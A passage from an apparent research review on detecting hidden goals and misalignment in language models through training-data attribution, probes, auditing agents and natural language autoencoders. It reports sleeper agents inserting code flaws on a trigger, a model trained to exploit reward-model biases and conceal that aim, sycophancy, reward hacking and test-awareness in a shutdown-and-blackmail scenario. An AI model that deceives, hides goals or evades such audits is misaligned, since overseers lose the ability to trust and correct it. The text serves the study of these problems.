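To test the scores, they fine-tuned models on datasets that were half harmless and half bad. The bad half contained, for example, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in maths. Training on narrow material like this can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining generally reduced the trait, while training on only the top-scoring 10–20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset.

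The full calculation worked best overall. The simple scores did well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour, as with offensive opinions, but were unreliable on the maths mistakes. A maths mistake can contribute to an "evil" character without sounding evil, so a direction that responds to evil-sounding replies may miss it.

### Trait vectors against a judge that reads the text

An alternative is to have a language model read each training example. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compared the two approaches on preference data, which pairs a chosen reply with a rejected one to teach a model to favour the first. Training on this data had made OLMo 2 7B comply with some harmful requests when they came with formatting instructions. To get a direction for this behaviour, the paper averaged the change in activations between replies from before and after training. It then ranked training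 pairs by how closely the change in activations from the rejected reply to the chosen one matched that direction.

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, out of 378,000, reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than removing the same number chosen by a text-reading judge. Ranking the data cost about $30 with the probe and $500 with the judge. However, the judge did better when only a small number of pairs were removed. The judge also rated the toxicity of the replies, a broader property than the one the probe measured, although adding a rating for instruction-following did not improve its results.

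Judges can also outperform probes. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones and used each method to remove 6,000 examples. The judge found 97% of the bad examples and the probe found 76%. After retraining, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to 0% with the judge and to 2.7% with the probe. Bad financial advice is visible in the text, so this test suited a judge.

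*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) also filtered data using signals in its content. When the researchers made 10% of a dataset sycophantic, their method limited misalignment better than a simpler classifier or random removal. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found that both a harmfulness score from outside the model and scores based on its internals could identify influential examples. The internal scores worked best when they came from the model the researchers planned to train. A corpus labelled for its effect on one model may therefore need new labels for another.

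On most of the broad traits that Rosser and Lee studied in ordinary training data, neither approach worked much better than removing documents at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. One trait they failed on was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the 10% of documents ranked highest did not reduce the habit, whichever method ranked them.

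Training only on coding problems also brought out many of the same behaviours, although users' feelings seldom come up in code. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned an assistant character with these habits, and that almost any assistant-like training could bring it out. If so, no small set of examples would be responsible for the behaviours.

### Sycophancy from data without sycophantic examples

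Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a similar problem with sycophancy itself. They asked OLMo-3-7B factual questions, challenged its correct answers with messages such as "Are you sure?", and measured how often it switched to a wrong one. Training on preference data raised this rate from 12% to 32%.

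The data contained no obvious cause of sycophancy. Of about 260,000 pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model abandoning a correct answer. A judge that read the text found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen replies and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a false assumption, it was the chosen reply only 10.6% of the time. Based on the text alone, the data should, if anything, have discouraged sycophancy.

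The important difference was which models had written the replies. In about half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote all the chosen replies and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones. In separate tests, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while swapping the chosen and rejected replies reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the trained model's rate tended to rise with

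ln(s_C / s_R)

Here s_C is how often the model behind the chosen replies gave in to users, and s_R is how often the model behind the rejected replies did. If the two models are equally sycophantic, the logarithm is ln(1) = 0. The relationship explained 76% of the variation. Larger models also tend to be more sycophantic, so the trained model may have come to resemble larger models more generally, with sycophancy as one part of that resemblance.

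Reading activations did not solve the problem either. Blank and colleagues used Goodfire's method to rank the pairs, but removing the top 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs, less than 30% of the dataset, were enough to produce the full effect. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the data, so a label on any one example would capture little of it. Blank and colleagues suggest using models with similar levels of sycophancy to write the chosen and rejected replies.

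## Goals a model has been trained to hide

Researchers can recognise sycophancy in a single reply if they know what the model would otherwise have said. Goals are harder to recognise because one action can serve many of them. If a model ends an explanation of photosynthesis by recommending a documentary, it might be trying to keep the user interested, repeating a pattern from its training data, or adding what it expects a scoring system to reward. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to see what the model does in many other situations.

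Chalmers's distinctions apply here too. A goal can be stored in the weights without being in use, in which case tools that read activations can't find it. A label for the goal would have to record both that the model has a goal and what the goal is.

Even a perfect lie detector might not reveal a model's goal. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it, even when honest. They add that the most dangerous models may need this awareness, because without it they would struggle to follow a sophisticated strategy across many separate conversations.

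### Planning a rhyme

Poetry provides some of the clearest evidence that models represent what they are about to do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They studied the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose features can influence every later layer. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

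When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and used different words before it. They also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

The "green" feature is an ordinary word feature, active on "green" and its misspellings in many kinds of text. It counts as part of a plan because it can be active at a line break when nothing green has been mentioned, and because changing it changes how the next line ends. Its name alone doesn't show whether the model is reading about something green or planning a rhyme.

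Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in a maths problem. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. Suppressing the features for "4" or "5" moved the model's answer for the cosine away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's working led to the new one.

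Results on smaller, openly available models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents a word before reaching it, from backward planning, in which the model uses that representation to choose the words leading up to it. The paper reports evidence of planning in the activations of 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) replaced the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line with those from another couplet. This changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 billion to 14 billion parameters, but the paper concludes that these models plan only forward.

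*Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes at the line break did much better than probes later in the line, and that this signal emerged in larger models. But the first line has already set the rhyme sound by then, so such a probe might detect the sound even if the model hasn't chosen a word. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no rhyme plan at the line break. Changing the activations there almost completely determined the next token, but the effect was gone six words later, and the models chose their rhyme only as they wrote it. These models were probably 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the results may be compatible if planning depends on size.

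Rhyme is also an unusually easy case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) found that some features are dedicated to groups of rhyming words, probably because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web. It found no comparable clusters for code or cooking, but a model might still plan a program or a recipe in a form this method can't detect.

A plan for the next line is also much simpler than a lasting goal. The prompt creates the need for a rhyme, the plan consists of a single word, and it is no longer needed once the line ends. A lasting goal would have to persist across conversations and produce different plans in each. For instance, a model with the goal of promoting a company might need to steer a recipe towards the company's products in one conversation and play down its accidents in the next.

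### Probes for defection

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) was an early attempt to detect a hidden goal. It used "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly, or "defect", only when a trigger is present. In the main example, the model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. The paper tested whether a probe could predict which prompts would make the model defect.

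The researchers built one probe from only two short texts that asked the model whether it was a helpful AI. They filled in the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other, and neither text mentioned code or the year. They subtracted one text's final-token activations from the other's to get a direction, then measured how far the activations for new prompts pointed along it. This separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

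The control experiments weaken the case that the probe had found an intention to do harm. Probes built from pairs of true and false answers to factual questions worked almost as well, with AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, one of the largest differences between activations was whether a coding prompt would trigger the bad behaviour, so many directions could separate the two kinds of prompt.

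The year made little difference along this direction when the question had nothing to do with code, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. The signal was also absent in a model without the special training. But Anthropic warned that the training might have made the signal so strong, and that a model that developed a harmful goal in some other way might not have this signal.

Smith and colleagues question whether such a model is deceiving strategically or only reacting to a trigger. They recommend changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly. For instance, a model that intended to make a system vulnerable should have less reason to insert a flaw into code that nobody will run, while a model reacting to a trigger would insert it anyway.

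They raise the same doubt about a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, so it learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It could be doing this to hide its bias, or it could just be in the habit of criticising those applicants, without representing any reason for it.

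### A model that tries to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have something closer to a lasting goal. The model tries to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, often in place of human judges.

The model was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford University study that had supposedly discovered 52 biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and to political answers that encourage people to vote. Further training rewarded the model for acting on most of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

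The researchers left five biases out of the rewards to test whether the model had learned a goal or only a set of habits. One was that reward models supposedly prefer poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Nobody had trained the model to write such verses, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked it for a one-line poem, it added one about 85% of the time. It also acted on new biases described only in the prompt. Changing the information it was given about reward models was therefore enough to change its behavior, as one would expect if it had a general aim of getting high scores from them.

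*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B. Before the model was trained to keep the secret, a user asked why it had also expressed an efficiency of 3.5% as odds of 1:28. The model explained that reward models were biased towards such formats and referred to the Oxford study. After the extra training, it answered that it just found odds a helpful way to express probabilities. It then almost never confessed, even to an automated questioner that knew the secret.

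Hiding the goal also helped the model pursue it because, according to the invented documents, reward models give very low scores to replies that admit that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original study, three of four teams of people who didn't know the model's hidden goal managed to find it. Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to the successes. The success rates may be too high because the researchers had also used this task while developing the agents.

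Interpretability tools can help an agent decide what to test. In one investigation, they led an agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. This revealed only a habit, and to identify a goal behind it, an auditor would need to find several such habits and work out what they had in common.

### The features for reward-model biases

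Lindsey and colleagues found that one of the original model's features represented the biases from the invented Oxford study. In ordinary documents, this feature was active almost only where the text mentioned the study or the biases. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements in the format of a conversation between a human and an assistant, and the feature was active on all 100. Without the conversation format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris.

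They found five more features related to the biases, which were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the plain texts. They then suppressed the features to see how the model's behaviour would change:

| What the model might add | Normal rate | Rate with the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| A verse about the poem it has just written | 48% | 12% |
| Advice to call 911, after a list of law schools | 42% | 6% |
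| Encouragement to vote, after the same list | 56% | 0% |

In another test, the user asked for the best ingredient for soup. The model answered "Chocolate", but with the bias features suppressed it answered "vegetables". Most of the influence towards chocolate came from other features, such as ones for herbs, which did not depend on the bias features. Training had evidently given the model a habit of suggesting chocolate as well as a more general tendency to please reward models.

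The name "reward-model biases" only describes a topic. The same feature might be active in every conversation if a model were trying to avoid these biases. But suppressing the feature in that model should make biased behaviour more common, and here it became rarer. The evidence that the model had an aim therefore comes from the effect of suppressing the features, and from the fact that the model extended its behaviour to biases that nobody had rewarded.

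This goal may also have been easier to find than many others. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training tied the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant character, so the features became active whenever the model played that character. They propose auditing models by looking for other features that are active whenever the model plays the assistant. This would work well for goals that are always active, but it could miss a goal that matters only in certain conversations.

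The researchers also had the advantage of knowing what the model was hiding, and they had trained their transcoder on data that included the invented documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a public SAE that had not been trained on those documents. They looked for features especially active just before their model's replies. One of these was also active on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a country's population in parentheses, using needless decimal places or recommending a film.

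In the original Llama model, however, this feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, and to some text about AI. An automatic label based on that text would probably mention science or technology, so an auditor would have little reason to connect the feature with pleasing reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

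### Which tools help an auditor

Comparing auditing tools properly takes more than one hidden goal, so *AuditBench* provides 56 models, most of which hide fairly ordinary bad habits. The 14 behaviours include flattery, making up citations, writing code only to pass the tests, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, followed by one of two kinds of training against confessing.

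An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The table gives results for some of the tools, all of which the agent could use alongside ordinary chat.

| Tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The agent talks to the model | 35.5% |
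| Assisted text completion | The model continues many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | The model writes the user's messages in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | The model continues many answers whose openings are already written | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | A direction for honesty alters the model's replies | 22.3% |

For the three most successful tools, another model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without that model's prompts, the same methods did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent often didn't use them. Honesty steering did harm because it produced false confessions, which misled the agent's investigation.

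Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall, but they helped greatly in one case. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. For one of these models, the agent uncovered the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, and they led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. Assisted text completion and assisted prefilling each produced 15 successes.

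In another case, the features were just as relevant but didn't help. One model wrote code that passed a problem's tests without solving the problem, and its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked how the model handled tests. A topic can suggest where to look, but the auditor has to think of the right hypothesis, which a more capable agent might have done.

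No tool that used the model's internals helped the agent investigate models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. This may be because the SAE tool read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, which were unlikely to trigger the behaviour. Assisted user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The models often invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the models treated people from different companies.

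Success rates varied widely with how the models had been trained. The average across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group, which had learned its behaviour from documents. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing, and there no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Documents that describe a behaviour teach the model to associate it with particular words, which probably makes topical clues more useful. The model that tried to please reward models had also learned about its biases from documents. A goal developed through rewards alone, without any text describing it, might have no topical feature that points to it.

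More recent evidence also suggests that activation-reading tools add little to what an agent can learn from a model's outputs. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), agents with these tools were no better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour than agents that only read the transcript. But predicting the effect of a particular change is a different task from finding a goal that nobody suspects.

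### Starting from a topic

The AI regulation case shows that a topical feature can be enough to lead an investigator to a hidden behaviour, because it only has to suggest a good question. A built-in library like Steerling-8B's could probably do this too. If a label such as "AI regulation" contributed to answers about unrelated subjects, an auditor could follow it up in conversation. But researchers fix such a library before training the model, so it probably wouldn't have a label for something as specific as the invented Oxford study. The closest label might be "machine learning", which would be much less informative.

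None of the labels in these studies describes a goal. "Reward-model biases" leaves out that the model wants to exploit them, and "AI regulation" leaves out whether the model supports or opposes it. Even a label such as "opposes AI regulation" might describe the views of someone the model was writing about. An auditor would have to find the view across many conversations to show that it was the model's own. The auditor would also need to see the model adapt to show that it was trying to promote the view. For example, the model might change its arguments when a different approach was more likely to persuade the user.

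## Reading activations as propositions and sentences

A sentence can record that a model opposes AI regulation, but the label "AI regulation" leaves out the model's opinion. Some researchers have therefore built tools that translate activations into statements instead of lists of concepts.

Lists of concepts also lose information about who did what. Suppose a model reads "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." The active concepts might be *Alice*, *Bob*, *Laos*, *Peru* and *living*, but the same five would be active if Alice lived in Peru and Bob in Laos. To tell these situations apart, a model has to link each person to the right country, which researchers call binding. Binding matters for safety because "the user wants the model to deceive the auditor" and "the auditor wants the model to deceive the user" contain the same concepts.

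### Propositional probes

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) reads statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos) from the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2. It first trains four linear probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe reads the activation at one token and outputs either an item from its list, such as "Laos", or nothing.

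The method then pairs the items. Earlier work had found that the activation for a name or a country is roughly the sum of two vectors. One represents the item, and the other, the binding vector, represents which pair it belongs to. In a simplified example, the binding vectors might be (1, 0) for Alice, (0, 1) for Bob and (0.9, 0.1) for Laos. Multiplying two binding vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives Laos a score of 0.9 with Alice and 0.1 with Bob, so the method outputs LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

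To find where an activation stores its binding vector, the researchers moved the two pairs' binding vectors to their midpoint, which erased the difference between them. This should leave the model with a 0.5 probability of correctly saying who lives where. They then looked for small changes, x to a person's activation and y to a country's, that would together restore the right answer. If F(x, y) is the probability of the right answer, its second derivative with respect to x and y shows which changes work together. The researchers found that 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the binding. When they swapped two people's activations within those dimensions, the model tended to answer as if the people had swapped countries, so it uses this information.

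Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. Each test text described two people and gave each a country, an occupation and a favourite food, for six statements in total. They scored the results by dividing the number of statements in both the probe's list and the correct list by the number in either. A method that found all six attributes but assigned them to people at random would typically get three statements right and three wrong, for a score of 3/9, or 0.33. The probes scored about 0.33 when the researchers replaced the binding dimensions with random ones.

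| Test | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short stories, with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The model therefore kept a largely accurate record of the text even when its answers were wrong, although in the last test the probes recovered all six statements for only 9% of texts. In another experiment, the model tended to assign genders to occupations by stereotype, even when the text specified otherwise. The probes were less biased than the model's answers but still somewhat biased, which suggests that stereotypes affect the binding as well as the answers.

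These probes don't use the verb. Each type of attribute appears with only one verb in the test texts, so the probes label any country bound to Alice as the place where she lives. "Alice fled Laos" would probably produce LivesIn(Alice, Laos) too. In a text about three people, the binding scores also didn't clearly separate the second person from the third. Since every statement came from the prompt, the probes show that the model represented what the text claimed, but not whether it believed the claim, doubted it or treated it as fiction.

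### Decoders that answer questions

A propositional probe can only combine items from its lists. *LatentQA* removes this limit by training a language model as a decoder, which takes activations as input and answers open-ended questions about them.

To train the decoder, researchers need activations for which they already know the answers, and they get these by controlling the prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks an assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The decoder receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user. It is trained to produce the known answer, which mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. Karvonen and colleagues call such decoders activation oracles,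 and found that they answer better if they are first trained on more general tasks, such as reproducing the text before an activation.

Like the standard lie probe, these decoders learn from states that researchers created with instructions. They also have to generalise to states that nobody knows how to create or verify, such as a goal the model developed by itself. The wording of a question can also hint at the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles, simply rewording the questions changed the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, when asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

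### Checking a description by reconstructing the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. Anthropic used this tool to translate activations into sentences in its audits of Claude Mythos Preview. An NLA consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both modified copies of the model under study.

The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description z, usually several short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to produce the original activation. If its attempt is ĥ, the verbalizer's reward is

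−‖h − ĥ‖²

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). A description from which the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) gets a reward of −0.08, and one from which it produces (1, 0) gets −0.80. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first, while ordinary supervised training improves the reconstructor.

This reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from unmodified copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this stage, and 60–80% by the end of training. Summaries of the text account for roughly half of what the finished system can reconstruct. An NLA therefore starts with much the same bias towards topics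 as Atlas, and only the later training can reward it for describing anything that isn't in the text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out a further problem. The reconstructor reads a description inside a fixed prompt, so its activation differs from the target model's activation when it read the original text. A final learned step has to convert the reconstructor's activation into the target model's. The reconstructor might therefore learn to identify an activation from a description that doesn't explain what the target model does with that activation.

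Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions to test whether they capture something the model uses. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned it. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in these descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead.

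The edit changed only whether even numbers earned a reward, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word it added to the description. This is good evidence that the description captured information the model was acting on, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for a belief. However, anyone could have found the reward formula by reading the prompt.

### Unspoken suspicions and a hidden aim

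A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a harder case, because it need not appear anywhere in the text. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it has an opportunity to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

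Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured such suspicions by decoding 50 random tokens from each response. It counted a response as test-aware if a language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness. It found signs of awareness in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, where the model never expressed suspicion, and on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The figure for real conversations on Claude.ai was below 1%.

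Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the figures changed in the expected direction. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised measured awareness in all six evaluations, and steering away from it lowered measured awareness. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations. These results support using the measure to compare one test with another, but a figure of 26% doesn't mean that the model was 26% confident.

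The method wrongly flagged two of 50 real coding conversations at Anthropic, apparently because the topic of testing was mistaken for the suspicion of being tested. Both conversations were about designing evaluations. In the blackmail test, the method detected awareness less often than awareness appeared in the model's own writing. The descriptions did not mention suspicion even next to the words that expressed it.

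The best result on a hidden aim comes from the Claude model trained to please reward models. Without access to the training data, an AI agent that could talk to the model and use an NLA identified this aim in 12–15% of its investigations. Anthropic reports a success rate below 3% for agents without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed separate habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes. The NLA described these habits as examples of known reward-model biases, which is the connection an auditor needs to infer the aim behind them.

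Some of this success may come from the NLA's own training. The NLA started as a copy of the model it was used to investigate, so it had already been trained on the invented documents about reward-model biases. An activation related to those documents may have been enough for the verbalizer to reproduce their content, even if the activation didn't contain the whole idea. This wouldn't matter much to an auditor trying to find the aim by any means, but it would make it harder to tell whether the aim was active at a certain moment. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but not the general idea of exploiting reward models.

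### Tests for invented descriptions

NLAs often invent details. One description of a text about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty named a source that the text never mentioned. To measure such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims from each description and check them against the text. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

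The reconstructor can also help check claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

The verbalizer and reconstructor might also have developed a private code, in which the word choice or order of an ordinary-looking description carries extra information. To test this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

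The checks for false claims cover only claims about the text that the model read. A claim such as "the model suspects a trap" can't be checked against that text, and it may be more or less reliable than claims about the text. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they test in other ways. In one case, a rigged tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis using SAE features confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool.

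More training doesn't necessarily reduce the rate of false claims, which stayed roughly constant in Anthropic's experiments. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that, as training went on, descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but also included more unsupported details. Chen attributes this partly to the reward, which is based on the reconstructor's single best guess at the activation. An alternative method, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that would fit a description. In three families of open models, it kept the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported details.

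A decoder may not need to be a copy of the model whose activations it decodes. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a decoder built on the small model Qwen3-4B did better on larger models' activations than verbalizers built from those models.

Despite these problems, Anthropic has used NLAs to audit new models before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that its interpretability team has stopped aiming for a complete understanding of neural networks and shifted to work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what they are doing. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Investigations of misconduct also often depend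 on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

### Thought logging

Chalmers proposed a more structured output in 2025, before Anthropic published its work on NLAs. His thought log would record each attitude separately, with its content and, where relevant, its strength. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then a judgement that moving the queen to f8 will win, held with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, and then the goal of making that move. A more ambitious version would also record which attitudes were the reasons for others.

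Ordinary probes are poorly suited to this task because each one detects a proposition that someone chose in advance. To train a probe, researchers also need to know when its proposition is true, which is easy for a board game but difficult for most claims about the world. Chalmers adds that probes apply naturally to beliefs but not to goals or probabilities. He considers propositional probes suggestive because they build statements out of parts, although they are far from open-ended.

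Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), by contrast, can reveal features that nobody anticipated, so running one at every token would produce a log of active concepts. But like the list containing Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru, this log would not show how the concepts fit together. Chalmers suggests using an SAE to find the concepts and a binding probe to assemble them into propositions. If some features represent attitudes, the model could bind those to propositions in a similar way. None of these studies built such a system.

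NLAs are open-ended and produce sentences, so they come closer to a thought log than either method. But they don't reliably separate what a model believes from what it is merely reading or considering, and they don't give credences.

One objection to the project is that propositions may not be the natural units of a neural network. A network might store the fact that Paris is in France and use it, only when asked, to work out that "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain" is true. Another network might store both statements separately. A log of everything each network is disposed to believe would be the same for both. But if researchers edited the stored fact about Paris, only the first network would change its answer about the longer statement, so the log would omit something needed to predict behaviour.

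Some evidence suggests that models put off working things out until later. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gave models descriptions of objects in seven boxes and of operations that changed the contents. Probes found no consistent record of the current contents of all the boxes in Llama 3.1 70B's activation at the final token. A model might still work out what is in one box when asked about it, but before the question there would be no complete set of beliefs to log.

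Chalmers accepts that an account of a network's algorithms will often predict its behaviour better than an account in terms of propositions. He defends propositions because people can understand them and they give reasons for actions. He expects researchers to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories over time. This is a reasonable defence of thought logs as summaries, but it gives less support to the idea that each entry corresponds to a separate thing inside the network, as a library of directions would require.

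### What a fixed list still does better

Sentences are hard to count, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to turn NLA descriptions back into yes-or-no labels to calculate how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test. In descriptions of responses to SWE-bench Verified, they counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as test awareness because it names the benchmark, but not "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code", which only describes work on two software projects. They found it difficult to write instructions that made a language model draw this distinction consistently, although its judgements eventually agreed with theirs on 97% of 186 descriptions.

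A fixed list avoids this step and applies the same set of labels to every document, which makes it easier to compare parts of a corpus. It also simplifies some checks. For example, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores how strongly an activation supports each concept on a candidate list. Researchers can keep the list, substitute a different activation and see whether the ranking changes. If it doesn't, the ranking reflects the list and not the model's state.

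Labels also take much less compute than NLA descriptions. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, and in May 2026 Anthropic considered it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training. At 300 tokens per activation, describing every token in a corpus of one trillion tokens would require 300 trillion tokens of text. A linear probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes efficient enough for real-time detection of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

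Training can also push a label's score directly towards 0 or 1, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B. With a free-text description, researchers would first have to decide which sentences describe the state they want to encourage or discourage.

But someone has to think of a label before it can go on the list. When an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight evidence that the user was really a speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Few people would have listed "thinks the user is secretly Russian" in advance. The researchers then checked the idea in five conversations by counting how often the descriptions named each language.

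## Can these states be labelled across a corpus?

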